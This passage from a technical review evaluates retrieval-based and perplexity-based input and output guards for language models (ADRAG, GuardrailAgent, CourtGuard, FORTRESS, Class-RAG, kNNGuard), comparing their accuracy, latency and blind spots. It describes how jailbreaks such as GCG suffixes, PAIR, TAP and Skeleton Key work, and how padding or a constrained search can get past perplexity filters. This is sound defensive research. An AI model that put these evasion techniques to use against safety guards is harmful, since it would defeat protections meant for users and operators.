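KL = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for label *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. If the teacher gives "unsafe" 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. It reaches zero when they agree. Training begins with the teacher alone, continues with both models together and ends with the student alone. Distillation made a difference: a 149-million-weight model that Guo and colleagues trained directly averaged an F1 of 0.792 over ten benchmarks, compared with 0.821 for the student and 0.831 for the teacher.

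Once the student is running, its knowledge base can grow in two ways. ADRAG stores prompts that users report or that staff review after flagging, provided each prompt has enough labels and they all agree. A language model also writes examples of threats that the safety policy describes but users haven't yet sent. The design calls for further distillation as the knowledge base changes, so in the long run ADRAG's updates aren't entirely training-free either.

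### How much of ADRAG's accuracy comes from retrieval

On eight benchmarks that Guo and colleagues didn't use to train the classifier, the student averaged an F1 of 0.849. WildGuard, which has seven billion weights, averaged 0.862, so the student reached 98.5% of its score with about a fiftieth of the weights. The student took 2.8 milliseconds or less for 90% of prompts, compared with 47 milliseconds for WildGuard. The search added about two milliseconds to the student's time.

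Small trained encoders do well on these benchmarks even without retrieval. An ordinary fine-tuned ModernBERT of the teacher's size averaged 0.842 on the same eight benchmarks, compared with 0.861 for the teacher, so the complete ADRAG method added about two points at that size.

The knowledge base may also have given ADRAG an advantage. Guo and colleagues describe building it from each dataset's training split. If that includes the eight unfamiliar benchmarks, ADRAG could look up labelled examples from the same sources as the test prompts, which WildGuard couldn't do. The test would then fairly represent an operator who has already collected examples of a new threat, but not one facing a threat for the first time.

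In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained several versions on one collection of jailbreaks, WildJailbreak, and tested them on six datasets. The average F1 was 0.557 without retrieval, 0.563 with retrieval alone, and 0.600 when the training also included the damaged examples. The table covers five of the six datasets and includes the share of retrieved examples whose label was the opposite of the prompt's.

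| Test set | Examples with the opposite label | F1 without retrieval | F1 with retrieval | F1 with retrieval and damaged examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildMix | 5% | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| ToxicChat | 1% | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 |
| ToxiGen | 20% | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 |
| Prosocial | 20% | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| Dynahate | 71% | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 |

A retrieved example can resemble a prompt but have the opposite label. On Dynahate, a hate speech collection, a guard that copied the label of a retrieved example would be wrong 71% of the time, and retrieval alone lowered F1 by almost six points. Training on damaged examples recovered most of the loss, but the classifier still did slightly worse than it would have with no examples. Misleading labels don't explain every drop, since F1 also fell on ToxicChat, where only 1% of the examples had the opposite label.

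This experiment gave retrieval alone little chance to help. The retrieval-only version accepted only examples with a similarity of at least 0.85, and found one for 14% of the prompts in WildMix and ToxicChat and for fewer than 1% in WildJailbreak. The version trained on damaged examples accepted similarities as low as 0.6 and found examples for at least 79% of the prompts in every dataset. Its higher score could therefore come from the training, from having more examples, or from both. Guo and colleagues argue that the training makes the looser limit usable, which is plausible given the Dynahate results.

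The results are still evidence against assuming that adding retrieval to an existing classifier will by itself improve its verdicts. They don't show how well ADRAG adapts after deployment, because none of the reported experiments measures the effect of adding records to a running system.

### Storing attack strategies and model responses

A knowledge base can hold more than labelled prompts. GuardrailAgent (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) has three separate stores. The first contains about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from public collections. The second contains summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, each describing how an attack works. The third contains about 900 answers that models gave after successful jailbreaks.

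GuardrailAgent first compares a new prompt with the three most similar jailbreaks in the prompt store and blocks it if the match is close enough. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the prompt follows any of the strategies in the paper summaries. If the prompt passes both checks, the main model answers it, and GuardrailAgent compares the answer with the stored responses. GuardrailAgent uses GPT-4.1-mini for the reasoning without fine-tuning it for the safety task, so the system is training-free in the strict sense.

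With ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model, GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% of jailbreak prompts at the input and 93.9% when it also checked the model's answers. Llama Guard 4, a fine-tuned guard from Meta, detected 72.0% with both checks. However, GuardrailAgent's stores already covered many of the attacks in the test. The prompt store included jailbreaks made with GCG and PAIR, two of the test's methods, and the paper summaries described both of those as well as AutoDAN and TAP. The result shows that the design works well on documented attacks, but it is weaker evidence of how well the design detects new ones.

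The two input stores were useful against different attacks. On ChatGLM3-6B, the strategy summaries alone were enough to detect most attack types. The stored prompts were more useful against PAIR and TAP, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites each prompt until it works. Chang and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts to try to stop them matching the stored prompts. This worked for 232 of them, but only 48 of those also got past the check against the strategy summaries.

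The prompt store contains jailbreaks but no safe prompts, so a harmless prompt close to a stored attack has no safe examples nearby to lower its score. GuardrailAgent blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. One of the prompts it blocked asked for a one-day itinerary from a travel guide in Rome. It matched a stored "jailbreak" that also requested a travel itinerary, which the public collection had apparently included by mistake. Nobody had removed this record because GuardrailAgent gathers its records automatically, choosing datasets partly by number of downloads.

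GuardrailAgent can also add a jailbreak prompt to its store when the input check misses it but the output check catches the answer. Starting from empty stores and using only this feedback, GuardrailAgent raised its input detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. It quickly learned to detect attacks with a fixed template, because one stored copy resembles all the others, but it did much worse on PAIR and TAP.

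The feedback depends on the output check, which may be a weak point. In another test, Chang and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had made the model give a harmful answer. GuardrailAgent's input check missed 13.7% of them, and its output check caught only 15.9% of those misses. An attack that passes both checks leaves no record, so someone has to find and report it. *LiSA* (2026) addresses the case where such reports are rare. It keeps the guard fixed and organises user reports into a structure the guard can reuse, so the operator needn't wait for enough examples to retrain it.

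GuardrailAgent is slow for an input guard. Its input check took an average of 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006 per prompt, mostly because it calls an outside model several times. ADRAG took less than 6 milliseconds, including the search. A delay of several seconds might be acceptable for a few suspicious prompts that a faster guard has set aside, but probably not for every message to a chatbot.

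### Storing policies

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) stores rules instead of examples. It divides policy documents into overlapping passages and embeds them. CourtGuard is an output guard, so it judges the main model's answer rather than the user's prompt, but an input guard could retrieve policies in the same way.

CourtGuard retrieves the passages most similar to the answer and gives them to two copies of a language model. One argues that the answer is harmful and the other defends it. After two rounds, a third copy acts as judge and gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for how seriously the answer breaks the rules and one for how likely it is to cause harm in practice. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. For example, an answer that clearly breaks a rule against weapons advice but contains nothing a reader could use would score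 3 and 1, for a total of 4, which is borderline.

CourtGuard, running on GPT-OSS-20B, averaged 87% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86 over eight test sets. WildGuard averaged 86% and 0.84. GPT-OSS-20B scored 85% and 0.82 when prompted to reason about each answer without retrieved policies or a debate. These gains are small for a method that calls a language model at least five times per answer, and Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge the extra delay.

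Changing the stored documents affected the verdicts. On JailJudge, a set of 300 answers to jailbreaks, CourtGuard was 84.0% accurate when its store held only a safety policy from MLCommons, an industry group. Adding OpenAI's usage policies raised accuracy to 88.7%. With Llama-3-70B as the underlying model, the same addition raised accuracy from 82.3% to 87.0%. With the MLCommons policy alone, that version was slightly less accurate than a baseline without retrieval, which scored 83.3%. The choice of documents therefore seems to matter at least as much as the debate.

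Suleymanov and colleagues also replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had CourtGuard judge 100 edits. It got 90 right, as did GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the guard that follows a policy supplied at run time. The ordinary GPT-OSS-20B got 86, a difference that could easily be chance. The test shows that an operator can move CourtGuard to a new subject by changing its documents, but it provides no evidence that retrieving passages works better than supplying the policy to a model that can follow one.

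Stored rules are most useful when the policy changes. If a health company wants to allow general wellness advice but not diagnoses, it can write that rule in a sentence instead of collecting examples that show where the line falls. Rules help less with detecting disguised jailbreaks, but this matters less for an output guard such as CourtGuard, because the harm is often plain in the answer.

### Giving the examples to the protected model

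Safety Context Retrieval relies on the protected model itself instead of a separate classifier. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) put the retrieved examples in the protected model's prompt, before the user's message. Each example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. The model then answers the user or refuses, as it normally would.

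The store begins with 50,000 plain harmful requests and their refusals. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the operator applies it to a batch of harmful requests, has a well-protected model write refusals, and adds the pairs to the store. For two of the three attacks in the study, adding 8 to 16 pairs to the 50,000 was enough for nearly all the retrieved examples to match the attack type.

In the main test, the store had 100 pairs for each attack. The attack success rate, averaged over three models with seven or eight billion parameters, fell from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM, which hides a reworded harmful request inside another task. It fell from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key, which gets the model to relax its rules, and from 13.3% to zero for harmful requests translated into Marathi. Skeleton Key still succeeded 32.6% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, so a model can be shown four examples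 of an attack being refused and still comply with it.

This store, like GuardrailAgent's, has no safe examples. Several refusals and an instruction to be careful come before every user's message, even a request for a recipe. Average scores on tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But those tests contain few questions that sound dangerous, so they can't show whether the model would write the drama student's scene.

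The method also gives the operator less control than a classifier does, because it produces no score and so has no threshold to adjust. The main model also has to run on every prompt, including obvious attacks. But because the same model judges the request and answers it, it can refuse only part of the request. It could write the poisoning scene and leave out the recipe, which a guard that only blocks or passes prompts can't do.

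## Can a test for unusual text catch what retrieval misses?

Every knowledge base has gaps, and an attack that resembles no stored record may get past a guard that relies on one. FORTRESS, which Chang and Tsai published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, searches stored examples but also runs a check that needs no record of the attack. It measures how improbable a language model finds the prompt's text. The idea is that some new attacks look strange even though nobody has recorded them. (An unrelated set of 1,010 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues at Scale AI, has the same name.)

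### The three parts of FORTRESS

FORTRESS consists of a semantic search, a perplexity test and one instruction-tuned language model. Chang and Tsai use the search to recognise known threats and the perplexity test to detect "zero-day" attacks, meaning kinds of attack that the guard's operator hasn't yet seen.

Chang and Tsai call both the perplexity analysis and the weighting of the signals "dynamic", which presumably means that the weights vary from prompt to prompt. Their abstract gives no formula for either. kNNGuard has one such rule, which gives more influence to whichever of its two scores is further from 0.5. Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DIESEL*, use another to steer a model's answer while the model writes it. For each candidate next token, DIESEL computes a safety score γ. This is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer so far, including that token, and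 any concept on a list of forbidden ones, such as "violence and violent crimes". DIESEL then ranks the candidates by

S = P + α · d · γ,

where *P* is the token's probability, α is a constant and *d* is the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores among the candidates.

DIESEL gives safety scores more weight when they differ more between candidates. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and α is 2. If their safety scores are 0.3 and 0.8, *d* is 0.5 and the totals are 0.90 and 1.10, so DIESEL picks the second, safer token. If the safety scores are 0.75 and 0.80, *d* is 0.05 and the totals are 0.68 and 0.38, so it picks the first, more likely token.

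An input guard could work on the same principle, relying on retrieval when a prompt's close neighbours agree and on perplexity when it has no close neighbours. But a rule that uses only these two scores cannot separate prompts that score the same on both. For example, a jailbreak containing machine-generated gibberish and a harmless piece of code might both have a retrieval score of 0.2, because they are far from every stored attack, and an anomaly score of 0.9, because they look very unusual. The language model would then have to tell them apart. The value of the perplexity test therefore depends on which prompts look unusual and how many of them are attacks.

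### How to calculate perplexity

Jelinek and colleagues described perplexity in 1977 as a measure of how difficult a speech recognition task is. For a language model, the calculation starts with the probabilities it gives to each possible next token as it reads. The perplexity of a text of *N* tokens depends on the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear in it:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

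Here, *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it. The formula is equivalent to multiplying these probabilities, taking the reciprocal of the product, and then taking the *N*th root.

Suppose two models split "Turn off the lights" into the same four tokens. One has read mostly English and the other mostly Marathi, and they give the tokens these invented probabilities:

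| Token | Mostly English model | Mostly Marathi model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| off | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| lights | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| All four multiplied | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 316 |

A perplexity of 3.2 means that the first model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among about three equally likely tokens. The second model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 316. Perplexity therefore depends on the model as well as the text, so an operator who replaces the model that computes it also has to choose a new threshold.

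The test can take little extra compute if a language model is already judging the prompt, because the model can calculate these probabilities in the same pass. But a guard such as Class-RAG puts retrieved examples before the prompt, so the probabilities also depend on those examples. If one example nearly matched the prompt, the prompt would be easier to predict and its perplexity would be lower. To measure how unusual the prompt itself is, the guard has to score it without the examples.

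### Attacks that look unusual

The perplexity test is best suited to attacks that a computer has optimised without regard for readability. GCG, one of the attack methods in GuardrailAgent's test, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, then tries many replacements for those tokens and keeps the ones that make the model more likely to comply. This process doesn't favour ordinary language, so the string usually ends up as a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

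Alon and Kamfonas proposed filtering prompts by perplexity in 2023. Ganon and colleagues say their filter removes overly complex inputs, but "improbable" would be more accurate than "complex". A long legal clause may be complex and still have low perplexity because it follows a standard form.

A filter that computes one perplexity score for the whole prompt is easy to defeat with padding. Suppose a harmful request of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20 and an optimised string of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 5,000. Because the two parts are equally long, the prompt's perplexity is √(20 × 5,000), or about 316. If the attacker adds 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, it drops to about 33.

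The operator can prevent this by scoring the prompt in short windows and using the highest score. A window that contains only the optimised string will score 5,000 however much prose surrounds it. But longer prompts have more windows and so more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless 20-token window has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the limit, a harmless 1,000-token prompt has a 39% chance of containing at least one that does. The operator would need a much higher limit for long documents than for short questions, and the higher limit would let through some of the less extreme attack strings.

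An N-gram model estimates probabilities more simply, by counting how often each token follows the few before it in a large collection of text. If "turn" appears 200,000 times and "off" follows it 40,000 times, the probability of "off" after "turn" is 0.2. An operator can look up which rare sequence made a prompt's score high, whereas a neural model's probabilities can't be explained so simply.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compares N-gram perplexity with perplexity from Llama2-7b, a neural language model. The two correlated well on Alpaca, a collection of instructions used to represent natural text. On a wider range of texts, Llama2-7b's perplexity in practice stayed below the N-gram perplexity. If that pattern holds, a prompt with an N-gram perplexity below 1,000 should also have a Llama2-7b perplexity below 1,000, so an operator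 could limit both with the simpler measure.

The exception was attacks designed to minimise N-gram perplexity alone, which show that an attacker who knows which measure a guard uses can optimise against it. The attacker only has to make the search discard any replacement token that would push the prompt over the perplexity limit. This leaves fewer tokens to choose from at each step, so the search may take longer or fail. The paper notes that early attempts to get attacks past neural perplexity filters, in 2023 studies by Alon and Kamfonas and by Jain and colleagues, were unsuccessful. The filters made attacks harder for the methods of that time, but an attacker with a better search method might still succeed.

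The paper also suggests that companies that run language models could make them significantly safer, with little loss of usefulness, by setting perplexity limits. That may be true for users who write ordinary English, but the comparison used a cleaned version of Alpaca, and a language model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions. The data therefore probably contains few of the typing errors, pasted fragments and changes of language that real users send. An operator who used it to choose a limit would probably underestimate how many real users the limit would block.

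### Attacks that read like ordinary prose

An attacker who writes in normal sentences can pass the perplexity test without trying to evade it. The request for a poison recipe as dialogue in a stage play might be new to the knowledge base, but its words and their order are ordinary. The same is true of a message from someone who claims to be a toxicologist and explains why the usual rules shouldn't apply. A perplexity score doesn't measure whether the explanation is true or what the person intends to do with the answer.

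Attacks written by a language model, such as PAIR and TAP, may look more normal than real users' messages. Language models tend to produce probable words, so their prose often has low perplexity. A harmless question typed in a hurry could easily have higher perplexity than either attack.

A guard that instead flagged unusually *low* perplexity, to detect machine-written attacks, would block much legitimate text. Standard letters, famous quotations and software licences also score low, and many people use a language model to write or tidy up their messages. The guard would also miss any attack that a person wrote in an ordinary way.

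Perplexity measures how unusual a prompt is compared with the text the language model learned from, while an attack is zero-day if the people defending the system haven't seen it. A perplexity test can therefore miss zero-day attacks, despite the claim that it covers them. The stage-play request, for example, can be new to the defenders without having high perplexity. An optimised string that an operator stored last month still has high perplexity, even though it is no longer new.

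The table below shows which prompts the two signals can separate.

| | Ordinary wording | Unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a stored attack | Reworded versions of known jailbreaks | Variants of known optimised strings |
| Far from every stored attack | New persuasive jailbreaks and most everyday requests | New optimised strings, some code, rare languages and badly typed questions |

Perplexity can help with the lower right cell, which retrieval alone would treat much like the lower left cell. But perplexity doesn't help with new persuasive jailbreaks, and it can't distinguish the attacks in the lower right cell from the harmless prompts beside them.

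### Harmless text that looks unusual

Typing errors raise perplexity because a misspelled word often breaks into several fragments that rarely occur together. Suppose a ten-token question has a perplexity of 20, and a typing error turns one token into three fragments, each with a probability of 0.001. If the other nine tokens keep their average probability, the question's perplexity rises to 53. A second such error raises it to 107. The same errors would hardly change the score of a message of several hundred tokens, so short questions are at much greater risk of false alarms.

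Code varies more in how predictable it is. A familiar loop may be easier for a model to predict than ordinary prose, but a line of compressed code, an encryption key or a string of product numbers may look nearly random. Such text is legitimate input for a programming assistant, but it can also hide a harmful request that an attacker has encoded in a form the main model can decode.

Languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data create a fairness problem as well as a technical one. In the first table, a plain request to turn off the lights had a perplexity of 316 because the model was trained on little English. A Marathi speaker's ordinary prompt would also score high under a model trained mostly on English. A limit low enough to block attacks translated into Marathi would therefore block nearly everyone who writes in Marathi.

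The operator can reduce these errors by comparing each prompt with harmless prompts of the same kind. One way is to calculate

z = (ln PPL − m) / s,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of ln PPL for that language or type of text. Suppose the means are 3.0 for English and 5.5 for Marathi, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4. A perplexity of 316 has a logarithm of 5.76, which is 4.6 standard deviations above the English mean but only 0.6 above the Marathi one. The guard would flag an English prompt with that score and pass a Marathi one.

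This adjustment requires a sample of harmless prompts for every language and type of text, and those samples are least likely to exist for the rarest ones. If the adjustment gives code a more generous limit than prose, an attacker can also try to evade the test by putting an optimised string inside something that looks like a code block. To prevent this, the operator would have to score the parts of a prompt separately and decide what to do with text whose type the guard can't identify.

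If optimised strings are rare, most of the prompts flagged by even a test with few errors would be harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which ten contain such strings. A filter that catches nine of them and flags 1% of the harmless prompts will flag about 109, and only about one in twelve of those will be an attack. It is therefore better to send a high-perplexity prompt to a slower guard, such as GuardrailAgent, than to block it.

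### What FORTRESS's results leave open

Chang and Tsai's F1 of 91.6% across nine safety benchmarks is high for a system without safety fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how often the guard would block harmless prompts. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a guard could score 91.6% by catching 91.6% of the unsafe prompts and blocking 8.4% of the safe ones, or by catching 86.8% and blocking 2.7%. A customer-service company would probably prefer the second guard, but it couldn't tell from the F1 score alone which one it was getting.

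If only 7% of prompts were unsafe, as in ToxicChat, the first guard's F1 would fall to about 60% and the second's to about 78%. Chang and Tsai don't name the nine benchmarks in their abstract, so it isn't clear how closely the mix of prompts resembles real traffic.

The speed claim has a similar gap. The abstract says the system is more than five times as fast as "leading fine-tuned classifiers" but doesn't identify those classifiers or the hardware. Based on times reported for other guards, a system five times as fast as WildGuard would take about 9 milliseconds per prompt, and one five times as fast as Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 would take about 91. ADRAG's small trained classifier would be faster than either.

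Overlap between the stored examples and the test prompts could inflate FORTRESS's accuracy figure, as it could for ADRAG and GuardrailAgent. The abstract describes neither the knowledge base's contents nor any steps to keep them separate from the benchmarks.

An average over benchmarks is the wrong evidence for the zero-day claim, even if there is no overlap, because it mixes the contributions of retrieval, perplexity and the language model. Chang and Tsai also report that adding data improves performance without slowing the system, but that result concerns threats that someone has already recorded. A direct test would remove every example of one attack method from the knowledge base, then run FORTRESS on that method with and without the perplexity test. It would need to cover fluent attacks as well as optimised strings, and its harmless prompts would need to include code, typing errors and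 several languages.

Such a test might show that perplexity adds little even against optimised strings. A GCG prompt usually contains the harmful request in plain words, followed by the string. A language model judge can read that request, and the semantic search may find similar ones in the store, so checking perplexity helps only when both would have missed the prompt.

The perplexity test may still be worth its small overhead as a safeguard for the judge, even if it rarely finds an attack that the judge would have missed on its own. A string that influences one language model can sometimes influence another, so an attack on the main model might also lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The perplexity test uses only the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, so a string optimised to mislead the judge will usually still have a high score. The attacker would have to find a string that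 influences the main model, misleads the judge and reads like normal text, which is harder than doing any one of these.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025) combines semantic retrieval with a trained classifier instead of a perplexity test, and also takes feedback from human reviewers. It first translates prompts from more than 100 languages into a common form, so a harmless Marathi request no longer looks unusual just because it is in Marathi. Translation may also remove some of the odd wording that a perplexity test relies on.

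Sentra-Guard likewise claims that its combination detects both known and zero-day jailbreaks. A trained classifier is more likely than perplexity to recognise a new persuasive attack, because it can learn from examples of manipulation written in normal prose. But it has to generalise from the attacks in its training data, and improving it later may require the retraining that FORTRESS is meant to avoid.

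## How does accuracy change as the knowledge base grows?

A guard that learns from added records should become more accurate as its knowledge base grows. The size of that improvement determines whether finding and labelling more records is worth the effort. Chang and Tsai report an improvement for FORTRESS, but their abstract doesn't give the number of records added or the scores before and after. Class-RAG reports scores for five library sizes, so readers can calculate how much each addition changed the scores.

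### What Class-RAG gained from new records

Chen and colleagues started with the CoPro library of 7,050 records and added prompts from the two other collections, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion. They used 30% of each collection for validation and the rest for testing. The new records came from the validation splits, which held 9,264 prompts in total.

To choose the records, they grouped the safe validation prompts into 1,000 clusters and the unsafe ones into another 1,000. They dropped every cluster with fewer than two prompts and kept one central example from each of the rest, which left 991 safe and 700 unsafe records. They then clustered these 1,691 records into fewer groups to make three smaller sets. The classifier always had the same weights and received four retrieved examples.

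The table gives the average AUPRC over the original test prompts and eight altered versions of them, with changes such as typing errors and stray spaces.

| Records added | Whole library | I2P++ | Change | Unsafe Diffusion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,050 | 0.235 | | 0.914 | |
| 212 | 7,262 | 0.501 | +0.266 | 0.959 | +0.045 |
| 425 | 7,475 | 0.554 | +0.053 | 0.963 | +0.004 |
| 850 | 7,900 | 0.577 | +0.023 | 0.964 | +0.001 |
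| 1,691 | 8,741 | 0.677 | +0.100 | 0.974 | +0.010 |

The first 212 records brought 60% of the total AUPRC gain on I2P++ and 75% on Unsafe Diffusion. After that, each doubling of the added records raised AUPRC by an average of 0.059 on I2P++ and 0.005 on Unsafe Diffusion.

One table in the paper lists the full library's I2P++ average as 0.912 instead of 0.677. The nine scores above it average about 0.68, and both the text and a second table give 0.677. The paper also reports 0.912 as the CoPro average for a version of Class-RAG with a different embedding model, so this is probably a copying error.

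### Why five sizes don't make a scaling law

Chen and colleagues conclude that performance "scales with the size of the retrieval library". Accuracy did rise with each addition, but the gains were uneven, which makes them a poor basis for predicting the effect of the next thousand records. On I2P++, the three doublings of the library raised accuracy by 0.053, 0.023 and 0.100.

Suppose an operator wants an AUPRC of 0.90 on I2P++. If each further doubling added 0.100, about 7,900 added records would be enough. At the average rate of 0.059 it would take about 23,500, and at the lowest rate of 0.023 about 1.4 million. The five scores give no reason to prefer any of these forecasts, and the gain per doubling must eventually shrink because AUPRC can't exceed 1.

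For some of the altered prompts, accuracy fell as the library grew. When stray spaces split the words, AUPRC on I2P++ fell from 0.525 with 425 added records to 0.486 with 850, then rose to 0.613 with the full set. The paper reports no repeated runs or error margins, so some of this unevenness may be chance.

The way Chen and colleagues made the smaller libraries may also have contributed. They clustered examples that were already the centers of earlier clusters and kept only the central example of each new cluster, so shrinking a library changed the kind of prompt it held as well as the number. Deleting records at random, several times for each size, would have better isolated the effect of size.

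### What the added records had in common with the test

The experiment shows adaptation to a new source of prompts, which is easier than adaptation to a new threat. I2P contains only unsafe prompts, so Chen and colleagues built I2P++ by adding photo captions from the COCO dataset, all of which they assumed were safe. I2P's 4,703 prompts and the 25,014 captions in COCO's 2017 validation set add up exactly to the 29,717 prompts in the two I2P++ splits. About 16% of I2P++ is therefore unsafe, and random scoring would get an AUPRC of about 0.16.

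With only the CoPro library, Class-RAG scored 0.235, not far above chance. The Llama-3-8B classifier that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned without retrieval averaged 0.141, slightly below chance. Both had plenty of room to improve, given any information that separated the two groups.

The classifier could have gotten that information from writing style. A typical caption plainly describes a photograph, while people who write prompts for image generators often add an artist's name or a phrase such as "highly detailed". Most of the 991 new safe records must have been captions, because captions made up most of the safe validation prompts. For a test caption, the updated classifier would usually retrieve two safe examples in the same style and two unsafe ones in a different style. It could then classify the caption correctly without judging whether the content was harmful.

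The CoPro library offered little for captions, as one input printed in the paper illustrates. The input is apparently a COCO caption about a clock tower behind a building, and the four retrieved examples describe an old man telling stories, another old man in vulgar terms, a dancing festival-goer and a giggling child. Stray spaces inside the caption's words probably made the search worse, but a library built from CoPro's harm-related concepts may not have held anything closer.

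COCO also has about five captions for each photograph. If Chen and colleagues assigned captions to the splits at random, about three quarters of the test captions described a photograph that also had a caption in the validation split. Clustering removed most of those validation captions from the library, but the example that represented each cluster would often have been similar to them. An operator facing a new attack rarely has records that match it so closely.

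The same doubt applies to Unsafe Diffusion, whose harmless prompts are also COCO captions. Its AUPRC was already 0.914 with the CoPro library, and the full addition closed 70% of the remaining gap to 1. Only 426 of the 9,264 validation prompts came from Unsafe Diffusion. If clustering kept a proportional share of them, they account for about 80 of the 1,691 new records. The captions added from I2P++ probably also helped, since they match the style of Unsafe Diffusion's harmless prompts.

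A test could rule out style as the explanation by adding only the new unsafe records, or by using harmless prompts that people wrote for image generators. Neither would require changing the classifier.

### More records in the library or more examples in the prompt

Library size determines how many records the search can choose from. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the library at its full 8,741 records and varied how many the classifier received, always retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

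| Examples retrieved | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.978 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.980 |

The first pair of examples produced 79% of the total gain on I2P++. Four examples did no better than two on the unaltered I2P++ prompts (0.791 against 0.795), so on average the second pair helped mainly with altered text. The gains had nearly stopped by eight examples.

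Adding records to the library helped Class-RAG more than retrieving extra examples for each prompt. It scored 0.632 on I2P++ with the full library and two retrieved examples, but 0.577 with half of the added records and four retrieved examples. Retrieving more examples also gives the classifier more text to read for every prompt, while a larger library mainly requires more storage and searching.

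The score with no examples, 0.303, is also a fairer baseline for judging the library, because irrelevant CoPro examples lowered the 0.235 in the first table. From the fairer baseline, the first 212 records account for 53% of the gain instead of 60%.

### Changing the bank without enlarging it

kNNGuard uses a much smaller store. Abdelfattah and colleagues recommend a bank of 100 prompts, although they also built one with 13,854, which took about seven minutes compared with eight seconds for the smaller one. Mindgard's account of the research gives accuracy for the 100-prompt configuration only. The recommendation would make sense if accuracy levelled off early, but it would also make sense if the developers simply valued quick setup.

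Ronchetti kept each bank at 100 prompts and varied the length of the prompts in it. The standard bank held only short prompts, of up to 256 tokens. In the mixed bank, half of the prompts in each class were longer than 512 tokens. A third version used two banks, one of short prompts and one of long prompts, and chose between them based on the new prompt's length. The table gives the AUROC of kNNGuard's combined score, averaged over two language models.

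| Bank | Records | Harmful content, up to 256 tokens | Harmful content, over 1,000 tokens | Factual errors, 257 to 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts only | 100 | 0.778 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Half short, half long | 100 | 0.746 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Separate short and long banks | 200 | 0.778 | 0.886 | 0.610 |

Replacing half the bank's records with long prompts raised AUROC on long harmful-content prompts by 0.155 without enlarging the bank. Keeping two full banks added only another 0.010, well within the margin of error, but it restored the accuracy that the mixed bank had lost on short prompts. That loss came partly from kNNGuard's standardisation, because the long prompts changed the bank's means and standard deviations.

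In the factual-error test, doubling the original 100 records made the guard worse. Ronchetti attributes this to a gap in length between the banks. An input of 300 tokens goes to the long bank, where every record has more than 512. But prompts of the same length had no such trouble in the harmful-content test, where the separate banks scored 0.870 and the mixed bank 0.862. The source of the records may also have mattered, because the long bank for factual errors came from different question-answering datasets than the short one.

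### How accurate a neighbour vote can become

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out in 1967 what the simplest neighbour vote, with *k* = 1, could achieve with unlimited data. Let *R* be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach using the same representation of the prompts. As the number of records grows without limit, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule with two classes satisfies

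R ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R(1 − R).

If the best possible error rate is 5%, the nearest neighbour will therefore be wrong at most 9.5% of the time.

*R* is rarely zero, because prompts that look the same can deserve different labels. A question about the fatal dose of a medicine might come from a nurse or from someone planning a murder. If 5% of the prompts at one point in the embedding space are unsafe, the best rule labels them all safe and is wrong 5% of the time there.

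With unlimited records, the nearest neighbour is at almost the same point as the new prompt, so its label also has a 5% probability of being unsafe. The rule makes a mistake when one of the two is unsafe and the other is safe, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If the ambiguity varies from place to place, the error is lower than the bound. For example, if half of all prompts lie in a region where none are unsafe and half lie in a region where 10% are, *R* is still 5% but the nearest neighbour is wrong 9% of the time.

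A vote among several neighbours removes most of the excess error. In the first example, three neighbours with equal votes would be wrong about 5.7% of the time. With 13 neighbours, the number kNNGuard uses, the error rate would be almost exactly 5%.

However, no number of records can bring the error below *R*, which depends on the embedding model. If the model puts harmful and harmless prompts in the same place, adding examples of both won't separate them. This may have happened in Ronchetti's factual-error test, where the sentence embeddings had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.49 with all three banks on passages of more than 1,000 tokens. An operator with this problem needs a different representation.

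### Why filling the space takes so many records

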